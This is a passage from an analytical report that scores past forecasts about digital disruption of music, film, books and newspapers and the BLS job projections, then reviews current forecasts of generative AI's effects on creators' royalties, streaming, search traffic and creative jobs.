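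The table gives the results for three rounds of projections. Those for the later two come from the 2006–16 and 2014–24 editions of BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

| Decade | Projected average growth | Actual average growth | BLS's total error in shares | Naive forecast's total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 13.0% | 3.4% | 13.6 points | 15.6 points |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 14.5 points | 15.8 points |
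| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 points | 21.1 points |

BLS's six steps of modelling beat the naive forecast, which assumed that the mix of occupations would stay the same, in every round, but never by more than 13%. In 2004–14, BLS was closer for 439 occupations and the naive forecast was closer for 320. BLS projected too little total job growth in the last round, after projecting too much before. Assuming full employment doesn't always make projections too high, because the result also depends on how far the economy was from full employment at the start.

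BLS reports that its 2014–24 projections got the direction of employment change right 86% of the time, but this score is for 22 broad occupational groups rather than hundreds of individual occupations. Only four of the groups shrank, so predicting growth for all of them would have scored 82%.

BLS got the direction of change in information sector jobs wrong in both decades. It projected growth for 2004–14, but the sector shrank. It then projected a slight fall, to 2.71 million jobs in 2024, but the sector grew to 2.94 million. The naive forecast did worse both times, with errors of 49% and 28%, because it extended the previous decade's trend, which was growth before 2004 and decline in 2004–14.

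BLS learned from the decline of print, and in 2015 it projected that print publishers would shrink by a quarter, from 412,300 jobs to 309,000 in 2024. Newspapers alone lost more than half their jobs in that time, so the total could have reached 309,000 only if other print publishers had grown. BLS therefore predicted the right direction but too small a decline, as it had earlier for printing.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found this pattern across the job market. BLS often gets the direction of change right but has historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. It can underestimate growth too, as when it projected 23% growth for data scientists and their number grew by 553%. BLS adjusts its projections for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence, which helps it avoid false alarms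 but makes large increases or decreases hard to project.

### Musicians, writers and other creators

BLS projected that payroll jobs for independent artists, writers and performers would grow 45% between 2004 and 2014, from 41,900 to 60,800 (Berman). That was more than three times the growth rate of the whole economy.

Payroll figures are a poor measure of independent artists, writers and performers. In 2004 they produced output worth $18.6 billion, or about $444,000 for each payroll job, compared with about $76,000 at performing arts companies. This is probably because most of the independent output came from self-employed people, whom the payroll count leaves out. A musician who leaves a record label to sell directly to fans might not appear in it.

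The occupational figures are more useful because they include self-employed people. In the 2014–24 evaluation, the share of all jobs held by people in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations changed by only 0.02 percentage points. BLS had expected a larger change, so the naive forecast was more accurate. Total payroll employment grew by about 13% over the decade, and these occupations must have grown at a similar rate, even as newspapers lost more than half their jobs. Because the group is broad, growth among designers or coaches could hide losses among reporters and photographers.

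These figures cannot show whether creators earned more, so they can't be used to test Forrester's forecast that musicians would gain $1 billion. They count people, so a well-paid composer and one who barely makes a living each add one to the total. They also miss much part-time creative work, because BLS stopped including second jobs in 2008. For example, a teacher who sells novels online in the evenings counts only as a teacher. If digital distribution let many more people publish without earning a living from it, the number of creators and their total sales could rise while employment in creative occupations stayed flat.

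### People who lost newspaper jobs

Newspapers had 377,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2000, but that is not the number of people dismissed. Workers in every industry retire or change careers, and BLS projects those departures separately from changes in employment. A newspaper that loses 3% of its jobs a year may be able to make many of those cuts by not replacing people who leave. That is much harder at almost 10% a year, the rate between 2007 and 2010, so dismissals were probably far more common then.

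The totals also cover every job at a newspaper, including sales, production, reporting, editing and work on the paper's website. They leave out journalists who moved to other online outlets or publish their own newsletters, so a reporter who did so would count as a loss to newspapers even while doing much the same work.

Growth in film and internet publishing does not mean that former newspaper workers found jobs there. A press operator whose small-town plant closed would have needed new skills, and probably a new home, to work at a search company. An economy can add as many jobs as it loses without the new jobs going to the people who lost theirs. Industry totals compare only the number of jobs at two dates, so they do not show who got the new jobs.

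## What the forecasts got wrong in common, and what they got right

Twenty-two forecasts from the music, film, book and newspaper cases have a timing ratio, because each named an event specific enough to date and a due date that has passed. Two of the music forecasts date from 2008. Forrester's *Digital Music To Surpass CD Sales By 2012* forecast that half of all music sold in the US would be digital in 2011, the year digital revenue did pass physical revenue. Jupiter, by then part of Forrester, expected digital music to make up only 41% of US music sales after five years, according to Hypebot's *US Digital Music Will Climb To 41% Of Sales In 5 Yrs*.

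The table adds four forecasts without a useful ratio, because the figures had moved the opposite way by the due date or the forecaster gave no baseline. A ratio from 0.7 to 1.3 counts as on time, using the same margin as Fye and colleagues. A forecast's size counts as right if the outcome was within roughly 30% of it, and "too high" means the forecast change was too large. A plus sign marks the minimum ratio of an unresolved forecast. A dash means the forecaster made no clear claim of that kind.

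The table excludes undated forecasts, such as Steve Jobs's dismissal of subscriptions, and forecasts not yet due, such as Goldman Sachs's for 2030. PwC repeated its e-book forecast each year with a later date, so the table includes only the 2013 version.

| Forecast | Years allowed | When or what happened | Timing ratio | Direction | Size | Sector | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester 2000: labels lose $3.1 billion by 2005 | 5 | 2003 to 2007, depending on the baseline | 0.6–1.4, about on time | Right | Right | Right | Partly: few artists left |
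| Jupiter 1998: $30 million of digital music by 2002 | 4 | 2003 or 2004 | 1.25–1.5, on time or late | Right | Too high | – | – |
| Jupiter 2001: $1.0 billion from subscriptions by 2006 | 5 | 2015 | 2.8, late | Right | Too high | – | Right |
| Forrester 2002: labels accept standard downloads by 2005 | 3 | 2003 | 0.3, early | Right | – | – | Right |
| Forrester 2002: $2.1 billion of digital music by 2007 | 5 | 2007, or 2009 without phone sales and royalties | 1.0–1.4, on time or late | Right | Right | – | Partly: ringtones, not songs |
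| Bowie 2002: music transformed by 2012 | 10 | 2015 | 1.3, on time | Right | – | – | Right |
| Bowie 2002: no copyright by 2012 | 10 | Not yet | 2.4+, late | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Forrester 2003: decline in music sales ends in 2004 | 1 | 2011 | 8, late | Wrong after 2004 | Right for 2004 | – | Wrong: discs led the rise |
| Forrester 2003: a third of music sales from downloads by 2008 | 5 | 2008 for all digital, 2010 or later for downloads | 1.0–1.4+, on time or late | Right | Right | – | Partly: total sales shrank |
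| Forrester 2008: half of music sales digital by 2011 | 3 | 2011 | 1.0, on time | Right | Right | – | Right |
| Jupiter 2008: 41% of music sales digital by 2013 | 5 | 2011 or earlier | 0.6 at most, early | Right | Too low | – | Right |
| Forrester 2003: on-demand films earn $1.4 billion by 2005 | 2 | 2008 | 2.5, late | Right | Too high | – | – |
| Forrester 2003: DVD and tape revenue falls 10% from 2006 to 2008 | 5 | 2008 | 1.0, on time | Right | Right | Right | Wrong: on-demand was too small |
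| Andersen 2000: $2.3 billion of e-books by 2005 | 5 | 2011 or 2012 | 2.2–2.4, late | Right | Too high | – | Right |
| Microsoft 2000: $1 billion of e-books by 2005 | 5 | 2011 | 2.2, late | Right | Too high | – | – |
| Microsoft 2000: e-books outsell print by 2008 | 8 | Not yet | 3.25+, late | Right | Too high | – | – |
| Forrester 2000: $251 million of e-books by 2005 | 5 | 2009 | 1.8, late | Right | Too high | – | – |
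| Forrester 2010: $2.81 billion of e-books by 2015 | 5 | 2012 | 0.4, early | Right | Right | – | – |
| PwC 2013: e-books overtake print in 2017 | 4 | Not yet | 3.25+, late | Wrong | Too high | Wrong: only genre fiction switched | – |
| Ballmer 2008: no printed newspapers or magazines by 2018 | 10 | Not yet | 1.8+, late | Right | Too high | – | – |
| Dawson 2010: US newspapers insignificant by 2017 | 7 | 2020 or 2021 | 1.4–1.6, late | Right | Too high | Right | Partly: phones, not tablets |
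| Dawson 2010: UK newspapers insignificant by 2019 | 9 | 2021 or 2022 | 1.2–1.3, about on time | Right | Too high | Right | Partly: phones, not tablets |
| Forrester 2000: book publishers lose $1.5 billion by 2005 | 5 | E-book sales were only $44 million in 2005 | None | Wrong | Too high | Wrong | Wrong |
| Forrester 2001: home video falls from 65% to 40% of studio revenue by 2006 | 5 | DVD purchases peaked in 2006 | None | Wrong | Too high | – | Wrong: cable did not replace discs |
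| BLS 2005: print publishers add 7% more jobs by 2014 | 10 | They lost 39% | None | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Video retailers' association 2008: home-video spending up 7% by 2012 | 4 | Down 12% by 2010 | None | Wrong | Wrong | – | – |

### How late the forecasts were

The median timing ratio is about 1.4 on the readings most favorable to the forecasters and about 1.6 on the least favorable. An event that a typical forecaster expected in five years took seven or eight. The ratios range from 0.3 to 8, but the 8 comes from a one-year forecast, so a seven-year delay makes the ratio very large. Between 11 and 16 of the 22 events came late, and only three came clearly early. The four unresolved forecasts don't affect the median, because even their minimum ratios are above it. If the four forecasts without ratios counted as late, the median would rise to about 1.8.

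These figures are weak evidence about forecasting in general. Forrester made ten of the 22 forecasts, and without them the median is at least 2.0. Six of the 22 concern e-books and mostly depend on a single event, Amazon's release of the Kindle in 2007. If Amazon had released a good e-reader in 2003, several of the late forecasts might have been on time. The table covers perhaps six or seven separate developments, and the forecasts were included partly because they were bold enough to attract attention. The table supports the claim that influential media forecasts were more often too early than too late, but it doesn't justify a correction factor, such as multiplying every forecaster's horizon by one and a half.

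### Right sizes and wrong causes

Nineteen of the 26 forecasts were right about the direction of change. Someone who predicted only that digital sales would rise and physical sales would fall would have done about as well.

The size of the change was harder to forecast. All seven forecasts that got it right came from Forrester, which also made some of the worst. Its 2003 forecasts for discs came from a single study but differed greatly in accuracy. According to the Sun Journal, Forrester expected revenue from DVDs and tapes to drop 8% by 2008 and revenue from CDs to drop 19%. Both figures seem to start from 2003, whereas the 10% fall in the table starts from 2006. DVD and tape revenue fell 7.5% between 2003 and 2008, so the 8% forecast was almost exact, but revenue from physical music roughly halved over the same period. Americans bought nearly 20% fewer discs in 2008 alone, according to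 the Los Angeles Times' *Digital music downloads set record but fail to make up for decline* (2008).

Of the seven forecasts that got the size right, only Forrester's from 2008 clearly got the cause right too. By then Forrester had dropped its earlier belief that digital sales would make up for the loss of CD sales. Its forecast that subscriptions would earn $459 million in 2012 was also close, since the 3.4 million American subscriptions that year would have earned about $0.4 billion at 2015's average price. But Forrester still expected downloads to be the mass market, and in 2015 streaming became the largest source of American music revenue.

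Forrester also changed its position on piracy. Its 2002 report cleared file sharing of blame, but a year later the firm estimated that downloads had cost the industry $700 million in CD sales in the previous year, according to TechNewsWorld's *Forrester Report Says Downloads Will Replace Discs*. A forecast that gets the number right but the cause wrong is little help in making the next one, because forecasters need to know the cause to judge whether a trend will last.

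### Which industries would suffer

Forrester's September 2000 study of music, films, books, video games and television rated music and books as the most endangered and films and games as much safer. It was right about music and, for several years, about films, but wrong about books, which still sell mostly on paper. Its forecast that authors would gain $1.3 billion may have come partly true a decade late. Author Earnings' estimates imply that Americans later spent about that much a year on e-books from outside the traditional publishers. But Amazon kept a share of that money, and traditional publishers' total revenue held up.

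The study left out newspapers, which lost about four-fifths of their jobs between 2005 and 2025. Forrester was looking for industries whose customers might copy the product without paying. Most newspapers already put their articles online free, and most of their money came from advertisers, who left for other websites. A ranking based on piracy would have missed this loss of advertising even if it had included newspapers.

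Four simple features of an industry might have produced a better ranking.

| Industry | Revenue from advertising | Bundling | File size | Attachment to the object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | About four-fifths | High | Small | Low | Advertising revenue down 87% after inflation, 2005–22 |
| Music | Little | High | Small | Moderate | US revenue still at least a third below its peak after inflation |
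| Films at home | Little | Low | Large | High until about 2006 | Disc sales collapsed but total spending rose |
| Books | Little | Low | Very small | High | Print still 76% of US consumer-book revenue |

Dependence on advertising distinguishes newspapers from the other media, but it doesn't distinguish music from books. File size explains why music suffered before film, but it wrongly implies that books, which have small files, were in the greatest danger. Attachment to the physical object fits books well, but it would have been hard to use in a forecast in 2000 because nobody could tell how strong the attachment was until a good alternative existed. Americans bought $16.6 billion worth of DVDs in 2006, for example, and gave them up within about a decade.

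Bundling, which means selling together things that some buyers would prefer separately, best fits the pattern of which media lost most. An album made people pay for a dozen songs to get the two they wanted, and a newspaper's job notices helped pay for its reporting, whereas a novel or a film is hard to split up. Television gives some further support. Cable companies sell bundles of channels, and cable's share of viewing has halved since 2021, while broadcast's has fallen by about a quarter. Broadcasters depend more on advertising than cable does, so their smaller decline counts against advertising as the main explanation, though live sport also helped them.

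Evans and Wurster used this reasoning in their 1997 warning about classified notices. So forecasters could have used bundling in advance, and at least two did. But four industries are too few to prove much. There are six ways to divide them into two that suffered badly and two that did better, so a feature that split them two and two at random would match the outcome one time in six. With four unrelated features of this kind to try, the chance that at least one would match is about 52%.

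### Why the forecasts missed

PwC's e-book forecast is the clearest case of extending early growth too far. It assumed that sales would keep rising by about as much as they had in 2012, but they were about to peak. A past trend can also understate a later decline. The Sun Journal reported that CD sales had fallen 15% in the three years before Forrester's 2003 forecast. At that rate, they would have fallen about another 24% by 2008. Forrester expected the decline to slow, but it sped up. Extrapolation did better than most other methods in the general studies described below, but it is riskiest in a product's first few years, as the e-book figures showed.

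Other forecasters ignored what a technology needed before people would pay for it. Jupiter based its subscription forecast on complete catalogues and portable devices that did not yet exist. The firm also kept cutting its forecasts for online music sales, which included CDs ordered from websites. It lowered its forecast for 2006 to $5.5 billion, and by July 2003 it expected $3.3 billion in 2008, according to Zee News. Digital music alone earned about $3.0 billion in 2008, so the lowest forecast was the closest, and it may have been too low once online CD orders are counted.

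Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) calls such obstacles "friction". Napster showed that people wanted music online, but the industry had no licensing agreements or workable way to charge for it. Even the audio format Apple used for iTunes required patent holders to agree to pool their patents and license them together on standard terms.

Some forecasts identified what buyers would require but misjudged when sellers would provide it. Forrester's 2002 list of what listeners would demand from a download store was right, but the labels accepted those terms in about one year instead of the predicted three. Andersen listed conditions such as devices that would not soon be obsolete and a wide choice of e-books, but its revenue forecast for 2005 assumed that sellers would meet them by then.

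Forecasters also assumed that one industry would repeat another's history. Forrester thought film was three years behind music. The International Recording Media Association, which represented disc makers, objected that people who downloaded single songs might not download whole films. Anderson's *Association Dis's Forrester's Research* reports that it also said Forrester had ignored people's preference for removable media and their reluctance to accept on-demand services. These objections were sound for the next few years, as on-demand films took 2.5 times as long as Forrester expected, but the disc market eventually collapsed.

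Forrester did better when it stopped assuming that film would follow music. Its *No Future For Paid Video Downloads* predicted that paid video downloads would give way to programmes funded by advertising, even though paid downloads were then the growing part of the music market. Paid video downloads did stay small, never reaching 5% of American home-video spending in trade figures that run to 2010. But the forecast was wrong about what would replace them first, since subscriptions grew much faster than advertising. YouTube, which relies heavily on advertising, later took the largest share of streaming on television.

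Some forecasters had a commercial interest in urgency. Dawson offered workshops for worried newspaper executives, and Microsoft used its e-book timeline to advertise its software. The table only partly supports the idea that this interest made forecasts too early. Microsoft's were much too early, but Dawson's ratios of 1.2 to 1.6 are close to the median, and the median for Forrester's ten forecasts is between 1.0 and 1.4.

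The disc makers, video retailers and Time Warner's Jeff Bewkes, who all had an interest in reassuring people, underestimated the change itself, while forecasters selling change mostly got its date wrong. But an interest doesn't make a forecast false. The American publishers' association had an interest in saying that fears for books were overstated, and it was right. Most of these forecasters also had little to lose from being wrong, since few clients or reporters would go back and check.

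### How the record compares with other studies

Researchers have scored much larger collections of forecasts, mostly about technology. The best known is a list of 100 innovations in the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They called these innovations very likely to appear by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade each one from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurd prediction. About 45% had an average grade of 2 or better and so counted as accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. On the most natural reading, they were far too confident.

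*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while forecasts in other fields did much worse. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. In their sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. The media forecasts loosely fit this pattern, since 19 of 26 got the direction right but at most eight of 22 got the timing right.

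A larger follow-up for the US Defense Department drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best. But the researchers could not use a forecast's method, subject and other recorded features to predict whether it would come true.

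Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and verified 435 of them, using the same 30% margin as Fye and colleagues. The table compares the main results.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Success rate |
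|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | About 45%, with no test of the exact year |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | 38% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | 35% |
| Media forecasts above | 22, one to ten years ahead | 14% to 36% |

Mullins found that economic forecasts did worst, with an 18% success rate, compared with 37% for technology forecasts. This matters for media because a forecast of e-book revenue depends on both technology and what people will spend. Microsoft predicted the weight and price of e-readers well but predicted spending poorly.

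Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16%. All the expert forecasts came from one study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the gap may reflect that study's difficult questions rather than the method. A random guess would succeed 21% of the time, more often than the expert forecasts did. The test showed only that no method was significantly worse than guessing, so Mullins went too far in concluding that every method beat it.

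Both studies found that events were as likely to come early as late, whereas most media events came late. Part of the difference comes from how they handled forecasts that had not come true. Mullins could measure timing errors only for the 236 events that had happened, and left out 12 extreme misses of more than 23 years, so the slowest events are missing. Leaving out the unresolved media forecasts in the same way would cut the number of late events from 11 to seven on the kinder readings, against three early events. Media events would still have come late more often than early, but the imbalance would be smaller.

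Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was disappointed by all of these studies, including the one he had commissioned. He found that old forecasts were often vague or hard to check, rarely came with odds and usually had no simple benchmark for comparison. Forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, and the studies could not show why some did better than others. He was also unsure how far the results applied to the forecasts that a grant-maker needs. Media forecasts are less vague and easier to check than most, because many gave dollar amounts that can be compared with figures trade bodies later published. They share the other problems, and nearly all of them lacked odds, so the table does not distinguish a forecaster who thought an event had a 30% chance from one who was certain of it.

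Newer work avoids some of these problems. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events five, ten and 25 years ahead. On slow-moving questions, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the AI industry, publishes forecasts for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The forecasters grade themselves, which may make the 48% success rate generous, but they also have to publish their failures. These one-year forecasts should be easier to get right than most of the media forecasts, but about a third were still wrong.

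### Amara's law

People often sum up the history of technology forecasting with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 and credits Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when Amara said it, though colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a similar saying in 1965, that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten.

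Licklider's version of the law is easier to test because it gives periods. Sixteen of the 22 forecasts allowed between five and ten years. If he was right, most of those events should have come early, but only two clearly did. Only one forecast looked a single year ahead, and it was much too optimistic, as he would have expected. Contrary to the law, longer forecasts were, if anything, more premature. The median ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6 for forecasts of up to five years and at least 1.6 for longer ones.

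Music subscriptions do fit the law. Jupiter expected far too much from them by 2006, and in 2008 Forrester expected only modest growth. By 2025 Americans had 106.5 million paid accounts. Digitopoly uses this history to explain both halves of the law, arguing that friction delays a new technology, and that businesses and users then reorganise around it in ways nobody planned. BLS's projections fit the second half, since they greatly underestimated how many jobs newspapers would lose in ten years.

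Other cases contradict both halves of the claim that forecasters overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasters underestimated the short-run fall in CD sales, and Forrester's 2010 forecast for e-books came true three years early. Forecasters overestimated the long-run prospects of paid downloads, which Forrester thought were the future of music but now bring in under 3% of the industry's revenue. Microsoft's e-book timeline is a particularly good test because it covered one technology over several periods. It was too optimistic about 2005 and 2008, and even more so about 2020, when e-books were supposed to make up 90% of titles sold.

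The law seems truer than it is partly because people apply it to technologies that eventually succeeded. Nobody looks back at a failed product and concludes that its long-run effects were underestimated. The law also doesn't say how long the short run or the long run is, so people can always claim that an unfulfilled forecast needs more time. If the long run means 20 years or more, the record of media forecasts barely tests the law, because Microsoft's forecast for 2020 is almost the only numerical one made that far ahead.

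## Current forecasts about AI, media and jobs

Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or video from a written request, reached the general public in 2022. Forecasters soon began predicting its effects on the industries that digital distribution had already changed, and a few of those forecasts have now reached their target dates. Forecasts about jobs in general are harder to check because most cover five years or more. Anyone checking them also has to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, strikes and the end of the pandemic.

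### Creators' royalties in 2028

CISAC is the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters, screenwriters and other authors. Its *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (December 2024) forecast that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of film and television creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. It also forecast that AI music would account for about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license background music to broadcasters and advertisers. Translators of subtitles and dubbing scripts would be hit hardest, with 56% of their revenue at risk.

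CISAC commissioned the forecast from the consultancy PMP Strategy, which describes its method in *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). The firm interviewed 50 people from the two industries between July and September 2024 and held workshops with CISAC's members. For music, it divided the royalties that the societies collect into segments and projected each segment to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. It then chose a "cannibalisation rate" for each segment, the share of revenue that AI output would take from human work. The size of the forecast loss depends almost entirely on these rates, which are judgements. PMP Strategy checked its assumptions with the collecting societies and CISAC's own staff, who wanted governments to act on the result.

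PMP Strategy measured the loss against a future without AI, so its forecast has the same weakness as Forrester's $3.1 billion forecast for record labels. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement from the French streaming service Deezer, puts the music loss at up to €4 billion by 2028. If that is 24% of the total, PMP Strategy expected music creators to earn nearly €17 billion without AI and nearly €13 billion with it. CISAC's members collected a little under €12 billion for music in 2023. Creators' royalties could therefore rise slightly over the five years even if the forecast is right, whereas most people would take "24% at risk" to mean that royalties would fall.

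The forecast is unresolved, with a minimum timing ratio of 0.5. It assumed that the rules on AI would not change and that AI companies would keep using music without paying for it.

### Many uploads, few listeners

Deezer has the best public figures on AI music because it began detecting and counting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025. The figures up to April 2026 come from Music Business Worldwide's *75000 AI generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* (2026), and the last one comes from Wendel.

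| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Average monthly increase since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 5,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | About 2,500 |

AI tracks made up 39% of uploads in January 2026 and 44% in April, which implies that other uploads held steady at about 95,000 a day. So far, AI music has added to human music instead of replacing it. Growth in AI uploads also seems to be slowing, though better detection may have inflated some of the earlier increases.

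Listening has grown far less. AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI music could therefore be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Revenue follows streams fairly closely, so even a 3% share would have to grow nearly sevenfold in two years to reach the 20% that PMP Strategy forecast.

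Deezer's figures may understate listening elsewhere, because it leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Some evidence suggests that listeners on other services hear more AI music than they realise. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. However, a single AI track in a large collection is enough to be counted in the 57%, and people who switch services may differ from those who stay. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to AI uploads.

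The low listening figures for AI music are more likely due to obscurity than to people hearing that it is AI and avoiding it. An unknown track with no promotion attracts few listeners, whether a person or an AI made it. In a 2025 blind test of two AI songs and one human song, 97% of participants could not tell them apart.

AI tracks can still take money from musicians. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams. If AI tracks took 3% of streams and the service paid for all of them, everyone else's royalties would be 3% lower, an eighth of the loss CISAC forecast. But streaming figures are weak evidence about music libraries, where PMP Strategy expected AI to do best. A shop or video producer who needs background music may care more about the price than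 about who composed it.

### Labels license AI companies

In June 2024 the major record labels sued Suno, whose software generates songs from written descriptions, for training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), Suno has since signed deals with the music companies BMG and Believe, and in September 2026 it replaced its earlier models with new ones developed with Warner, BMG and Believe. It also limited how many songs subscribers can download each month.

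The first settlement came 17 months after the lawsuit, whereas the labels took more than three years after suing Napster to license a download store with songs from all of them. Universal, which is still suing Suno, announced its own partnership with the AI voice company ElevenLabs the same month. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such deals as a way to turn AI companies from defendants into paying customers.

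Many disputes remain. Sony is still suing Suno, which admitted in September that it had taken training audio from YouTube. The German collecting society GEMA won a case against Suno in July, and its Danish and Canadian counterparts have sued. Round Hill Music, a publisher, is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion and says it does not intend to settle.

CISAC's forecast assumed that AI companies would pay nothing, so licences make part of it less likely. But a licensed AI song competes with human songs as much as an unlicensed one does. Licences signed by record labels also do not guarantee that much of the money will reach songwriters, whom CISAC represents.

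### Search and publishers' traffic

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. With 2026 nearly over, Google said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue from search and related services rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion.

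These are Google's own counts, and they include searches that AI answers. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that the company had combined its AI summaries and its chatbot-style search into one service. Gartner did not define "traditional" search or name a starting year. If the term means search that returns a list of links, it may have fallen by a quarter, but Google does not publish the figures needed to check this. On the ordinary reading, which Gartner's advice to advertisers implied, the forecast got the direction wrong.

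Search Engine Journal had objected that Gartner assumed search engines would stay the same, and this criticism proved good. Its other argument, that AI answers cost too much to replace ordinary search, has held up badly. It noted that a chatbot subscription cost $20 a month and limited users to 40 questions every three hours, but Google's Gemini chatbot has since reached a billion users.

Publishers did lose search traffic, though mostly not in the way Gartner described. When Google answers a question on its own page, searches can rise while fewer people click through to the websites that supplied the information. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. Over two years, visits from search engines fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites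 and 22% for sites with more than 100,000. Chatbots sent less than 1% of publishers' traffic, so they made up for very little of the loss. Chartbeat's figures do not show how much of the decline AI answers caused, because Google also changes how it ranks pages.

The 280 media executives surveyed by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism for its 2026 predictions expected search traffic to fall by an average of 43% over three years. That is about 17% a year, half the 34% fall in page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025. The executives were forecasting a slowdown, and they may prove too optimistic, like the forecasters who expected CD sales to fall more slowly after 2003. Total page views on the sites Chartbeat measures fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025 because readers arrived in other ways. Chartbeat considers a fall of that size normal.

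### Books, illustration and film

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-written books. Amazon requires authors to tell it when they use AI to generate a book but does not show this to readers, so outsiders have no equivalent of Deezer's figures. In September 2023, Amazon limited authors to publishing three new titles a day through its self-publishing service, which suggests that some accounts had been uploading far more. As with music, the number of titles would be a poor guide to sales. Authors have also received some compensation. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded.

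The evidence of lost work is stronger for illustrators and translators. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 800 of the society's 12,500 members replied, and those who had lost work were probably more likely to answer.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job advertisements on a large online marketplace for freelancers. They compared work that AI could do with work that needed manual skills, before and after the new tools appeared. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21% relative to the manual group. Advertisements for making images fell 17% after image generators came out. This is fairly good evidence of an effect, but it covers only short freelance jobs, which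 clients can stop buying at short notice. A studio with staff illustrators would probably adjust more slowly.

*Future Unscripted* (2024), a study by the consultancy CVL Economics, surveyed 300 entertainment executives and forecast that AI would disrupt nearly 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years, including 118,500 in film, television and animation. The Animation Guild and other artists' organisations sponsored the study. The forecast period is almost over, but employment figures cannot confirm the forecast because "disrupt" covered jobs that employers merged or changed as well as those they cut.

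The Wall Street Journal reported that about 100,000 people worked in Los Angeles County's film industry at the end of 2024, down from 142,000 two years earlier. But writers and actors went on strike in 2023, studios cut spending after the streaming boom, and productions moved to places with lower costs. These causes are enough to explain a large fall without AI.

### Frey and Osborne, and Hinton on radiologists

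Forecasts that computers would take large numbers of jobs were common before generative AI. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on the answers, using nine measures of how far a job depended on dexterity, creativity and social skills. The model estimated the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in their data, and they counted those above 70% as high risk.

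Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would vanish within 20 years. The study mentioned "perhaps a decade or two", but did not attempt to estimate how many jobs computers would actually replace. American payroll employment grew by about 13% between 2014 and 2024. There were also more accountants and auditors a decade later, although the model had given their work a 94% probability of being automatable. The popular version of the forecast is doing badly after 13 years, although the 20 years have not yet passed.

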